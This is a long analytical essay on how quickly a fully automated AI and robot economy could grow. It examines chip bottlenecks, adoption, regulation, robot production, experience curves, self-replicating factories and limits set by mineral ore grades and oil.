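The essay also cites evidence that differences in technology and institutions explain more of the income gap between countries than differences in accumulated capital do. None of those countries could manufacture workers, so the evidence doesn't directly test an economy that can. It gives a better reason to doubt that every country could run such an economy equally well.

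### Chips

The reader who told Binder that advanced chips might be the bottleneck still expected fairly fast growth, but doubted that chips' small share of total capital settles the question. This reader thought the main issue was whether extra spending can speed up such a complex industry at all. Chips might become the bottleneck around the fourth doubling even if they weren't at the first. Another reader thought that the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, might be hard to multiply, but that producers could make more of the older chips much more easily.

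*GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories from 1990 to 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to build on average, depending on the region. If the chip industry had to double every year and a factory took two years to build, the factories under construction would always need three times the capacity of those in operation. The makers of lithography machines would have to expand early enough to equip them all. A small industry can grow this fast more easily than a large one because the rest of the economy can spare the materials, though something other than materials may limit its growth.

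More efficient software would reduce the number of chips needed to run a given number of AI workers. GATE starts from an estimate that software efficiency improves at a rate of 70% a year, which roughly doubles the work a given chip can do each year. If that continued, the number of AI workers could double every eight months even if the number of chips doubled only every two years. Binder's results don't depend on such progress.

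His simulation can't show whether a chip shortage would slow the build-up, because the 71-industry tables combine chips with computers and other electronics. Such a shortage is therefore one of the more credible reasons to expect the build-up to take longer than he calculates.

### Slow adoption

New technology usually takes years to spread. Binder argues that this can delay the expansion but not stop it, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to spread more like an influx of skilled employees than like cars or railways, since an employer can give them a task without first rebuilding the workplace. That comparison fits software best, because someone still has to build a robot that can open a mine and ship it there.

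In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from June 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about whether adoption would ever be fast enough. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, expects a great many small obstacles, none decisive by itself. Many jobs leave no written record for an AI to learn from, so a robot might have to learn them on site, at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops take a season to grow, and engineers have to build a rocket and watch it fail before they can improve it.

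Besiroglu replies that a richer economy could avoid much of the waiting by spending more. Engineers could launch dozens of different rockets at once instead of one a year, and computer simulations could replace some of the tests. Clancy rightly considers this speculative, but most of these delays concern research or farming. Binder's simulation requires no new research, and machines can multiply without an increase in food production. The delays that still matter are the time it takes to build and equip factories, which Binder includes as construction lags, and the time robots need to learn each job, which he leaves out.

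Clancy also argues from history. In his simplified example, machines take over 1% of the tasks needed for innovation each year, and the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. But innovation also becomes harder, so each task needs 1% more work a year. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at about 2%. He thinks this resembles the twentieth century, when industry automated a great deal but growth did not speed up.

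Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each replaced a narrow kind of work and required costly changes around them, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. Clancy agrees that the pattern would not hold if automation were much faster or complete. Clancy's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that full automation will come soon, but it is little help in predicting what would follow if it did.

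### Regulation

Builders need planning permission and environmental reviews, and engineers and plumbers need licences. Clancy expects governments to adapt such rules to AI, but at the slow pace of democratic politics. Besiroglu thinks the gains from automation would give people strong reasons to change or evade the rules. He also points out that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year, so enforcing a ban on AI would soon require extensive surveillance.

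Cheap training might let a hobbyist hide an AI system from regulators, but a steel mill and its power supply can't be hidden, so rules could still slow the growth of physical industry. If they raised the average construction lag from six months to a year, the first doubling in Binder's simulation would take 5.8 years instead of 4.3.

Binder relies instead on industry's ability to move. If one American state bans the robots, investors can build in another, and if the US holds back, China may not. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology. The argument is persuasive over decades, because only one country has to allow the robots. It is weaker for the first few years, when that country would still depend on the few that make chips and machine tools, and they could refuse to sell.

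The Foundation for American Innovation essay doubts that institutions could survive such a pace. China grew around 10% a year, but it started poor and could copy richer countries. The essay argues that forcing 30% annual growth past today's regulations would mean violating property rights on a massive scale. An automated industrial zone in a desert would avoid many of these conflicts, though not those over roads, power lines and mines elsewhere.

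### Demand for the output

The same essay objects that production has to end in something people want. If owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, output would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the world would fill with unused factories and equipment, much like China's empty housing estates. Individual desires also have limits, since even a billionaire has only 24 hours a day to enjoy what he owns.

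Binder answers that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That leaves plenty of unmet need at the start, though people could only buy the goods if they had enough income, and wages alone might not provide it once machines did the work. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, which a fully automated economy would complete in about a decade at the pace of his simulation. Growth would then depend on new wants, such as larger homes, space projects or weapons.

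Clancy also argues that if some industries grow explosively but people don't want much more of what they make, those products become cheap and count for little in GDP. Weak demand is thus a good reason to expect GDP to grow more slowly than physical output, and physical growth to slow after the first several doublings. It gives little reason to expect the first doublings to fail, because at that stage investors would be buying machines to make more machines.

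### Rivalry between states

Binder argues that competition, including military competition, would keep reinvestment high. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times as much output as its rival for building weapons.

But weapons don't add to productive capacity. A government that fears an attack next year has to build missiles now instead of machine tools. Fear of war also makes people value the future less, which in Binder's consumption formula lowers the share they reinvest. Rivalry encourages reinvestment most when each side expects a long contest and feels safe in the meantime.

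Rivalry would make little difference at first. In the simulation with a six-month lag, raising the reinvestment share from 50% to the maximum shortens the first doubling by about ten weeks. Raising it from 30% to the maximum saves 14 months. The effect grows with each later doubling, so rivalry affects how long rapid growth lasts more than how soon it begins.

### Doubts about automation and doubts about growth

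Forecasts that seem to contradict each other are often about different scenarios. Daron Acemoglu, one of the best-known sceptics among economists, expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2% over ten years, according to Potlogea and Ho. Binder objects that such estimates essentially assume AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. In a survey that Clancy and Besiroglu cite, 20% of economic experts thought that AI developed over the following ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, and 61% were uncertain. Neither forecast is based on machines being able to do everything, so neither shows what economists would expect in that case.

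Clancy and Besiroglu debate whether, if AI could do most or all human tasks, economic growth per person would reach at least ten times its average over the past century, or about 20% a year, for a decade or longer. Clancy puts the chance at 10% to 20%. Besiroglu starts at 65% and ends the debate by calling anything from 25% to 75% reasonable. He also gives about an 80% chance that such AI will arrive this century. Combined with his initial 65%, that implies a roughly 52% chance that the AI arrives and growth reaches that rate.

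Potlogea and Ho also think that people are probably too confident if they give growth above 30% a year by 2100 less than a 1% chance or more than a 99% chance.

Binder interprets the usual economic forecasts of slow growth as predictions that full automation won't happen. He says these predictions may be right, but they are claims about technology, not economics. Much of Clancy's case fits this interpretation because it rests on obstacles that keep machines from taking over tasks. But Clancy also distrusts any growth model applied so far outside experience, and the objections about demand and institutions would remain even if the robots worked perfectly.

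Two people could both give explosive growth a 10% chance for different reasons. One might think full automation has a 10% chance of happening and would almost certainly cause such growth. The other might be nearly sure that full automation will happen but think it has only a 10% chance of causing explosive growth. If robots opened a mine without human help, the first person should raise their estimate sharply, and the second should hardly change theirs. The second would learn more from whether the mine's owners could get the permits, chips and customers to open ten more.

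## Estimates from factories, robots and self-copying machines

Input-output tables cover the whole economy. A simpler method is to estimate how long a single factory or robot takes to earn the cost of a second one. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar did this in two ways for Forethought's 2025 research note and got about a year both times.

### Dividing the cost of factories by their output

Davidson and Hadshar divide US manufacturing's capital (5.4) by its yearly value added (2.6) and get about two years. (Value added is an industry's sales minus the cost of the materials and services it buys.) They give both figures in billions of dollars, but the unit should be trillions. The error doesn't affect the result, because it cancels in the division. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put manufacturing's value added at $2.68 trillion in 2022, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series. All private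 fixed assets in the US total $66.3 trillion, according to FRED's *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets*, and $5.4 trillion would be a plausible 8% of that.

Paying for a second set of factories takes two years, which differs slightly from the time capital takes to double. If every new machine started producing immediately, capital would double in 0.693 × 2, or 1.4 years. But machines wear out and take time to install. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year and new capital takes six months on average to start producing, the doubling time rises to about two years.

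The $5.4 trillion also leaves out the mines, power plants, railways and builders that manufacturing depends on, and much of what manufacturers make is food, medicine and paper. Binder's tables deal with both problems. With free labour and current plant use, they give a doubling time of 1.1 years, close to 1.4. The two results are not independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the approach, and both calculations use data from the same agency.

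Four corrections then move the estimate from two years to "roughly 1 year or less".

**Labour.** Value added includes wages, which Davidson and Hadshar take to be very roughly half of costs. This is about right, since manufacturers paid their employees $1.25 trillion in 2022, according to FRED's *Compensation of employees*, or 47% of value added. If robots cost as much as the workers they replaced, paying for a second set of factories would take 3.8 years. If they cost 8% as much, as Binder estimates, it would take 2.1 years.

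Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of labour. In Binder's results, emergency operation around the clock raises growth by about 40% over current operation, which shortens the 2.1 years to 1.5. That gain outweighs the cost of labour if robots are as cheap as he thinks, but not if they cost as much as people.

**Haste.** Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and building them faster may cost more. Davidson and Hadshar think this is a small factor because companies in a hurry have built very ambitious factories in under a year.

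**Better management** is the largest correction and has the weakest support. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could make workers about twice as productive, by bringing them closer to the best workers, and firms about three times as productive, by running them like the best firms. They reduce the combined sixfold gain to between twofold and fourfold because new factories are hard to build quickly. Binder's corresponding gain is only about 17%. It shortens 1.5 years to 15 months, while Davidson and Hadshar's range shortens it to between four and nine months.

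The lower figure is easier to defend, because part of the gain only saves labour that is already cheap. A well-run factory wastes less material and leaves fewer machines idle, but its furnaces don't melt steel three times as fast.

### Waiting for a robot to pay for itself

For their other estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoid robots that can do any physical task a person can, at today's robot prices. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and gets twice as much done per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

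MacAskill and Moorhouse make nearly the same calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Their robot also costs $100,000, replaces a worker paid $50,000, does five times as much work and costs $25,000 a year to run. They give the return as 200% a year, though their inputs imply 225%. The five-fold figure is generous, because a robot running non-stop works only 4.2 times as many hours as someone on a 40-hour week. The rest has to come from the worker's holidays and sick leave, and from the robot doing better work.

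The price of a robot is uncertain too. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of parts alone at $30,000 to $150,000 per robot and gives under $20,000 as a common long-term target. At the value Davidson and Hadshar give the work, a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks and a $150,000 one in seven and a half months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short, mainly because of the cost of new factories. The price of a robot today includes a charge for the factory that made it, spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles in one year, the economy also has to build as much factory space again within that year, so the charge is ten times as high. How much this matters depends on how large the charge was to begin with:

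| Factory costs as a share of today's robot price | Time for a robot to pay for itself and the new factories |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 30% | 15 months |
| 100% | 2 years |

Davidson and Hadshar argue that this problem disappears at a doubling time of about two years. That matches the last row, which treats the whole price as factory costs. If factory costs make up a more realistic share of the price, the correction is smaller.

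They also expect a steep penalty for rushed construction, because doubling the robots in five months would mean building factories within weeks. Robots that earn 2.4 times their price each year could double in number every 3.5 months if new capacity started work immediately. According to the formula for construction lags, an average lag of six months raises that to 6.5 months, and a lag of a year raises it to nine. Slow construction alone therefore doesn't raise the doubling time to the one to two years that Davidson and Hadshar reach at this point in their estimate.

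Finally, Davidson and Hadshar cut the estimate to a year or less by assuming that half the cost of building a robot goes on human thinking, which AI would do almost for free. Half looks high for an established industry, since all manufacturing pay, including manual workers' pay, is 47% of value added. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the first. They put the overall result at about a year in the main text, but at "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix.

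A more basic problem is that $40,000 is what a labourer earns while labour is scarce. The first robots would take jobs that already have machinery, materials and customers, but somebody would have to build a workplace for the hundred-millionth, or its work would be worth very little. The payback time therefore indicates how profitable the first robots would be, but is a poor guide to how fast the whole loop could run.

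The manufacturing figures let us add the missing cost of machinery. US manufacturers employ about 13 million people, so each worker uses about $415,000 of capital and adds about $206,000 of value a year. A robot and its share of the machinery would cost $515,000. If running day and night tripled output per worker, the robot and machinery would pay for a second set in ten months. If output rose by only 40%, as in Binder's results, this would take 21 months. The machinery costs four times as much as the robot, so even a free robot would shorten these times by only a fifth.

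MacAskill and Moorhouse's second example leaves out wages. If an automated factory can build another in two years, and three-quarters of these factories are doing so, their number doubles every two and a half years. They add that robots could at first multiply faster than they pay for themselves, because high returns would attract outside investors. The number of robots would then depend on how many the factories could make.

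### How many robots the factories could make

In Epoch AI's study *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (April 2026), Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that demand for them is then almost unlimited. They assume that people still run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots.

The reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for force, is the part most likely to run short. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. A simple humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the entire supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far more plentiful. Reducers require precision of micrometres but no clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise production 10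 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Building the factories would also take time. Denain and Rivière allow six to nine months for a new one in China and more than two years in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Reported construction times for Tesla's Shanghai plant range from 168 days (Binder) to eight months from groundbreaking to trial production (Denain and Rivière) and ten months (MacAskill and Moorhouse). Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Given these constraints, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

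For comparison, they estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with production doubling every six months. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts the number above 20,000, while the model in Yole Group's *Market and Technology Trends* predicted sales of about 8,000. There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet, but production would reach about 64,000 if the trend continued. Tesla alone planned to make at least 50,000 that year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, but it set that target when it was still aiming for 5,000 in 2025.

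Interact Analysis found that only about a tenth of these robots made in 2025 went into real-world applications, and the rest were mostly used for research, data collection and entertainment. Denain and Rivière therefore consider the six-month doubling time a poor basis for prediction. Yearly production of robot arms, which factories have used for decades, takes eight years to double.

Going from 16,000 humanoids to between 5 and 15 million in five years would mean doubling production every six or seven months. Such rapid growth in a small industry would not show that steel or motor production could grow at the same pace. If each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, ten million robots would do the work of about 1% of the world's workforce.

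Yole expects sales of only 136,000 humanoids in 2030, because it forecasts an ordinary market without a sudden leap in the robots' ability. Alden, in *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*, reports an even wider range of forecasts, from a pessimistic Goldman Sachs case of 700,000 a year by 2035 to Elon Musk's prediction of 10 billion humanoids by 2040. He points to another possible shortage, of the rare-earth magnets in robots' motors.

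### Experience curves

All these estimates hold technology constant, but products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain practice. An experience curve describes this with a simple rule. Each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production / starting cumulative production)^(−b)

If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, and about three doublings halve it. If every kind of machine cost half as much to build, the same output would buy twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. They have no trustworthy data on robots and rely on other products:

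| Product or sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| The economy as a whole | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK | 1 |

The first four rows come from a 2013 paper by Béla Nagy and colleagues. The rows for agriculture, the whole economy and chips come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured research spending rather than units produced. Applying these rows to robots assumes research doubles whenever the number of robots does. ARK published no raw data for its figure.

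A range of one to five doublings leaves out the slower half of chemicals, energy and agriculture, which need up to ten. These industries would supply a robot economy with materials and power. Robots make up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so if their cost halved and nothing else changed, growth would hardly speed up. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any type of capital with a less favourable curve could hold back the rest.

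The curves also don't prove that production causes the savings. For most successful products, sales grew and costs fell at fairly steady rates, so the same data fit a rule in which costs simply fall with time. Nagy and colleagues found that the two rules predicted past costs about equally well. But the rules give very different forecasts if ten doublings take ten years instead of fifty. Savings caused by production would arrive five times as fast, but if savings depend on the passage of time, for instance because engineers have to wait for long tests, most would not have arrived after ten years.

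Small errors in the assumed rate of cost decline grow large over many doublings of production. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the cost curve for solar panels to robots. They assume that cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production and that cumulative production rises 100,000-fold, or 16.6 doublings. This cuts the cost by 97.5%, so a $100,000 robot would cost about $2,500. But they also report that solar panels became more than 200 times cheaper over a similar expansion, while the 20% rule gives only a 40-fold fall. Matching the 200-fold fall would require a 27% drop per doubling. Two reasonable readings of the record therefore give final costs that differ five-fold, even for one of the best-documented products.

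Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate furthest. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots, if each used as little energy as a human body. That is a billion times as many as manufacturers had produced by 2025. Their three cases all start with a doubling time of one year. By the end, the doubling time is a few days in the conservative case, a few hours in the median case, and less than a second in the aggressive case. Nothing made of metal can be mined, smelted and assembled in under a second, so at least the aggressive curve must break down long before its end.

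The problem is largely that the calculation starts from an industry that hardly exists yet, which leaves room for many doublings. Energy use could double only about nine times before reaching 5% of sunlight. If the whole economy's doubling time starts at a year and halves with every three doublings, it falls to about six and a half weeks after nine doublings. With the slowest curve in Davidson and Hadshar's range, five doublings per halving, it falls to 15 weeks. Both would be extraordinarily fast, but still much slower than doubling in hours.

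### Designs for self-copying industry

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon, and published the plans in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The factory would start from a seed of about 100 tonnes, including mining robots, chemical plants, machine shops and assembly robots. A canopy of solar cells would supply the power, and lunar soil would supply the raw materials. The group thought the factory could build a copy of itself in a year.

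The designers aimed for the factory to make 90% to 96% of its parts and expected to ship the rest from Earth, particularly computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. They called these "vitamin parts" because the factory would need only small amounts but could not do without them.

Shipments from Earth would have to double along with the factories. If the vitamin parts made up 4% to 10% of the mass, the first copy would need 4 to 10 tonnes of them. In the tenth year, when 512 factories were each building another, the new copies would need 2,000 to 5,000 tonnes. A system that makes 96% of itself can therefore grow exponentially only while the chip industry on Earth can increase its supply at the same rate.

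*Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems* (1995), by Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt, describes a self-copying system for deserts on Earth. Its robots, called auxons, would be 10 to 30 centimetres long and run on electrified tracks between solar cells and small workshops. High-temperature furnaces would extract ten common elements, including iron, aluminium, silicon and carbon, from desert soil and air. Lackner and Wendt expected the system to grow on a scale of months, faster than the lunar factory.

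They did not fully work out the colony's material needs, so the design has no seed mass as definite as NASA's 100 tonnes. Copper is not among the ten elements, so aluminium would have to replace it in the wiring. Computer chips need extremely pure silicon and small amounts of many other elements, and heating desert soil in a furnace provides neither.

Nobody has built anything like either design. The RepRap, a 3D printer developed by Adrian Bowyer's group at the University of Bath, first copied its own parts in 2008. It prints about half of them, not counting screws. People have to buy the motors and electronics, supply the plastic and assemble the printer. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, uses its own robots to make new ones, but other companies supply many of the components, and people build the factories. These examples show that machines can do parts of the work, but they don't provide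 a doubling time for a system that starts from ore.

### Organisms as a speed limit

Living things copy themselves completely, and Davidson and Hadshar use them to estimate how fast machines might eventually multiply. In warm conditions, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double within days. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, take about six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse add duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under two days, and a bacterium that doubles in less than ten minutes.

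Both pairs of researchers infer that robot industry might eventually double in days or weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and accept a disadvantage now to build faster later. Predators and disease also would not hold machines back.

The comparison does show that the laws of physics allow a system with sensors, muscles and a brain to copy itself within days. But a fly starts with sugar, fat and protein that other organisms have already made, as if a factory could pick up finished motors and circuit boards from the ground. Industry has to start with rock, and just separating iron from oxygen takes at least 7 megajoules per kilogram of iron, whatever the design.

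Duckweed is a better comparison because it makes its own food from sunlight, air and dissolved salts. It still grows quickly, so ready-made food can't be the whole explanation. But duckweed takes in its raw materials from water and air, without mining or smelting, and it needs much less material to capture each unit of sunlight. A square metre of duckweed contains some tens of grams of dry matter, while a square metre of solar panel contains ten kilograms or more.

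Industry has to make things that organisms don't, such as steel and computer chips. Chipmakers take about three months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips. If the economy doubled every week, chips finished today would have been started when it was 8,000 times smaller. If it doubled every six weeks, as rats do, it would have been four or five times smaller, which is difficult but not absurd. To double within days, industry would need a completely different way of making computers.

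Davidson and Hadshar suggest a way around this, in which simple machines could first multiply rapidly, as insects do, and then switch to building more complex ones on instructions from AI. That would provide a huge workforce very quickly, but it would still have to build steel mills and chip factories and wait for the chips to be made.

### Whether smaller machines would be faster

Davidson and Hadshar expect smaller machines to copy themselves faster, just as bacteria multiply faster than flies, and flies faster than rats. They regard nanotechnology, in which machines build things at a very small scale, as the last stage of industrial growth, and cite Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) for the engineering.

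The basic argument is sound. If an arm is a tenth as long and its tip moves at the same speed, it completes ten times as many movements per second. Each movement carries a thousandth of the mass, but the arm also weighs a thousandth as much, so it handles its own weight in material ten times as fast. Smaller machines also have more surface area relative to their volume for taking in materials and giving off heat.

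Tiny machines lose part of this advantage when there are many of them. A pile of tiny machines has to take in materials and get rid of heat through its surface, just as a large machine does. Bacteria double in minutes in a well-stirred flask, but not in a heap a metre deep. Spreading the machines out in a thin layer avoids the problem until the layer covers the available land.

Some processes work worse at a small scale. Small machines have more surface relative to their volume, which helps them stay cool but also makes a small furnace lose its heat, so tiny machines would be bad at melting steel. They would have to build with materials they can assemble at moderate temperatures, as cells do with carbon compounds. A machine that carries everything needed to copy itself also has a lot of equipment that is idle most of the time, whereas an excavator doesn't have to carry its own repair equipment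 because a workshop can repair it.

Some molecular manufacturing is clearly possible, since cells build proteins one molecule at a time from genetic instructions. MacAskill and Moorhouse see engineered cells as one route to more general molecular machines. Nobody has yet built a molecular machine that can make a wide range of industrial products, let alone a copy of itself. The fastest doubling times in this literature therefore depend on technology that doesn't exist, while the estimates of around a year are based on existing factories.

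## Minerals and fossil fuels

Factories like today's are made largely of metal and run mostly on fossil fuels. People have already mined many of the best deposits, so an economy that doubled every year or so would soon depend on poorer ones. Binder estimates how much more capital mines would then need and how much that would slow growth.

### Reserves, resources and ore grade

Ore grade is the metal's share of the ore's weight. Copper ore now averages roughly 0.5%, so a mine must process about 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper. The International Copper Association, an industry body, defines reserves as deposits that companies have found, measured and judged profitable. Resources include reserves, known deposits that might become profitable, and undiscovered deposits that geologists expect to exist.

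Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, a data sheet from the US Geological Survey (USGS), puts world mine production at 23 million tonnes in 2025 and reserves at 980 million. As of 2015, the ground still held 1.5 billion tonnes in identified deposits and an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. Miners have extracted about 0.2 billion since then, which leaves some 4.8 billion. (Binder's figure of 2.1 billion tonnes for identified resources includes 0.6 billion that miners had already taken out by 2015.)

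Copper reserves are thus 43 times yearly production, enough to last 43 years if production stayed constant. If production instead grew from today's level at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, they would last five and a half years.

### Why poorer ore costs more

At a copper mine, machines dig up rock, crush it and separate out the grains that contain metal. This produces a concentrate with about 30% copper, which a smelter turns into pure metal. If the ore contains half as much copper, the mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so it needs roughly twice the energy and equipment. The smelter's work per tonne stays the same because the concentrate still contains about 30% copper.

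Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, reports that ore with 0.7% copper required about 77 megajoules per kilogram of copper for mining and concentrating, and another 47 for smelting and refining. At a grade of 0.1%, mining and concentrating take seven times as much energy, but the total rises less than five-fold.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites two studies that broadly support this rule. Fizaine and Court (2015) compared 34 metals and found that halving the grade raises total energy use by about half. Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016) found a steeper increase for mining and milling alone, because poor ore also needs finer grinding. Binder assumes that mining capital per tonne doubles when the grade halves.

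### Skinner's barrier

Brian Skinner, a geologist at Yale, argued that this gradual increase ends in a jump for scarce metals such as copper, lead, zinc and silver, each of which makes up less than 0.01% of the Earth's crust. In ordinary rock, their atoms replace more abundant atoms of similar size in the crystals of common minerals. Most form their own mineral grains only where geological processes have concentrated them to about 0.1%. Crushing can free these grains, but a processing plant would have to break down a whole mica crystal chemically to extract the copper in it.

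| Energy to produce a kilogram of copper (megajoules) | 0.7% copper | 0.1% copper | 0.01% copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper in its own sulphide grains | 123 | 584 | 5,400 |
| Copper inside mica crystals | 850 | 5,700 | 56,000 |

At equal grades, producing copper from mica takes about seven to ten times as much energy as producing it from sulphide ore. But the poorest sulphide ores contain about 0.1% copper, and large bodies of common rock contain less. Producing copper from rock that contains 0.01% takes about 100 times as much energy as from the poorest sulphide ore, and about 460 times as much as from ordinary ore. Binder's range of 100 to 1,000 times fits these figures. Producing today's 23 million tonnes a year from such rock would take more than twice the energy that the whole world now uses.

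Nobody has produced copper this way on an industrial scale. Skinner extrapolated his figures from experiments on extracting aluminium from clay, and thought they were, if anything, too low. It is also uncertain how little ore lies between the two kinds of deposit. *Long-term adequacy of metal resources* (1977), a USGS publication, says only that most of the metal in the crust may be in silicates, the family of minerals that includes mica.

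Miners would probably stop well before the barrier. Page and Creasy (1975), in *Ore grade, metal production, and energy*, did not expect anyone to mine copper for ordinary electrical and construction uses at grades below about 0.20% to 0.25%. Skinner (1976), in *Second iron age ahead*, predicted that a second iron age would begin within a century.

### Copper for a larger economy

About 800 million tonnes of copper have been mined so far, based on the USGS figure of 600 million by 2015 and a little over 20 million a year in the ten years since. Binder assumes that nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take another 800 million tonnes. The International Copper Association's *Stocks and Flows* estimates that only two-thirds of the past century's copper is still in use, in which case doubling the stock would take about 530 million tonnes.

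The table combines both estimates of the copper needed with Binder's estimates of grade and capital.

| Size of the economy | Additional copper (billion tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining capital per tonne, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 2.1 to 3.2 | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 4.8 to 7.2 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

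Known reserves would cover the first doubling of the economy. Growing five-fold would require deposits that nobody has found yet, and growing ten-fold would require at least all the copper the USGS expects to exist. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the economy would grow ten-fold in four years.

Binder's estimates also become less reliable down the table. He reads the grades from curves that Gerst built in 2008 for 1.8 billion tonnes of mineable copper. Total extraction would stay within that amount in an economy twice today's size but go far beyond it in the others. Binder himself says that smooth extrapolation probably breaks down for an economy ten times today's size.

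An economy that mainly builds factories might need less copper than these figures suggest. Flanagan reports that building construction uses 42% of copper products in the US and industrial machinery only 7%. Much of the copper in buildings is in homes, and the economy could double its machines without doubling its homes.

Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical uses. It conducts 61% as well for the same cross-section but is a third as dense, so an equivalent aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large. *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) notes that aluminium is a poor substitute where space is tight.

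Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, so the half-kilogram needed to replace a kilogram of copper takes 7.5 kilowatt-hours. A power station that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 80 megajoules of fuel to supply that. This is less than the 123 megajoules in Skinner's table for ordinary copper ore, although it leaves out the energy for preparing the aluminium ore. If manufacturers have enough time to redesign products, a shortage of copper could make wiring bulkier without making it many times more expensive.

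### Abundant and scarce metals

Industry can mine iron and aluminium from rock that is only one to ten times richer than the average crust, according to *Rock-to-Metal Ratio*, a study of mine waste. Platinum and gold have to be 100 to 1,000 times more concentrated than average. The difference largely determines Binder's estimates of how much more capital each metal would need per tonne:

| Metal | Economy 2 times today's | 5 times | 10 times |
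|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Iron ores contain between 30% and 65% iron, so producing a tonne of iron from the poorest ore takes only about twice as much rock as from the best. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, and producers could extract it from clay if bauxite, its usual ore, ran short. Electricity for smelting limits the supply of aluminium more than the availability of ore does.

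Nickel has few rich deposits. Only 1.7% of nickel resources are in the highest-grade tenth, compared with 15% to 20% for iron and zinc. Binder expects an economy that has grown ten-fold to mine nodules, the metal-rich lumps on the deep-sea floor. One region of the Pacific holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel in nodules, twice the reserves on land. It also holds about 230 million tonnes of copper, less than half of what the first doubling would need. As of 2025, nobody had mined nodules commercially, because the international rules were still unfinished.

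Dysprosium keeps the magnets in electric motors strong at high temperatures, and most of it comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. It occurs together with other rare earths, so miners have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in material that a growing economy might not want. Motors can work without dysprosium, for example by using ferrite magnets, but these store only a tenth as much magnetic energy.

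The world produces 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium a year. One type of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water, needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt of capacity, so the yearly supply would be enough for fewer than 20 gigawatts of new capacity. Another type needs no iridium. Binder gives identical figures for dysprosium and iridium without deriving them, so both are probably rough guesses.

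### Oil

Because burned oil can't be reused, Binder asks how much new oil it would take to build a second capital stock. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far and can still recover about 1,500 billion. Investment has averaged a quarter of GDP, and the industries that produce investment goods use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the rest of the economy. From this he estimates that building the present capital stock took about a third of the oil extracted so far, or 500 billion barrels.

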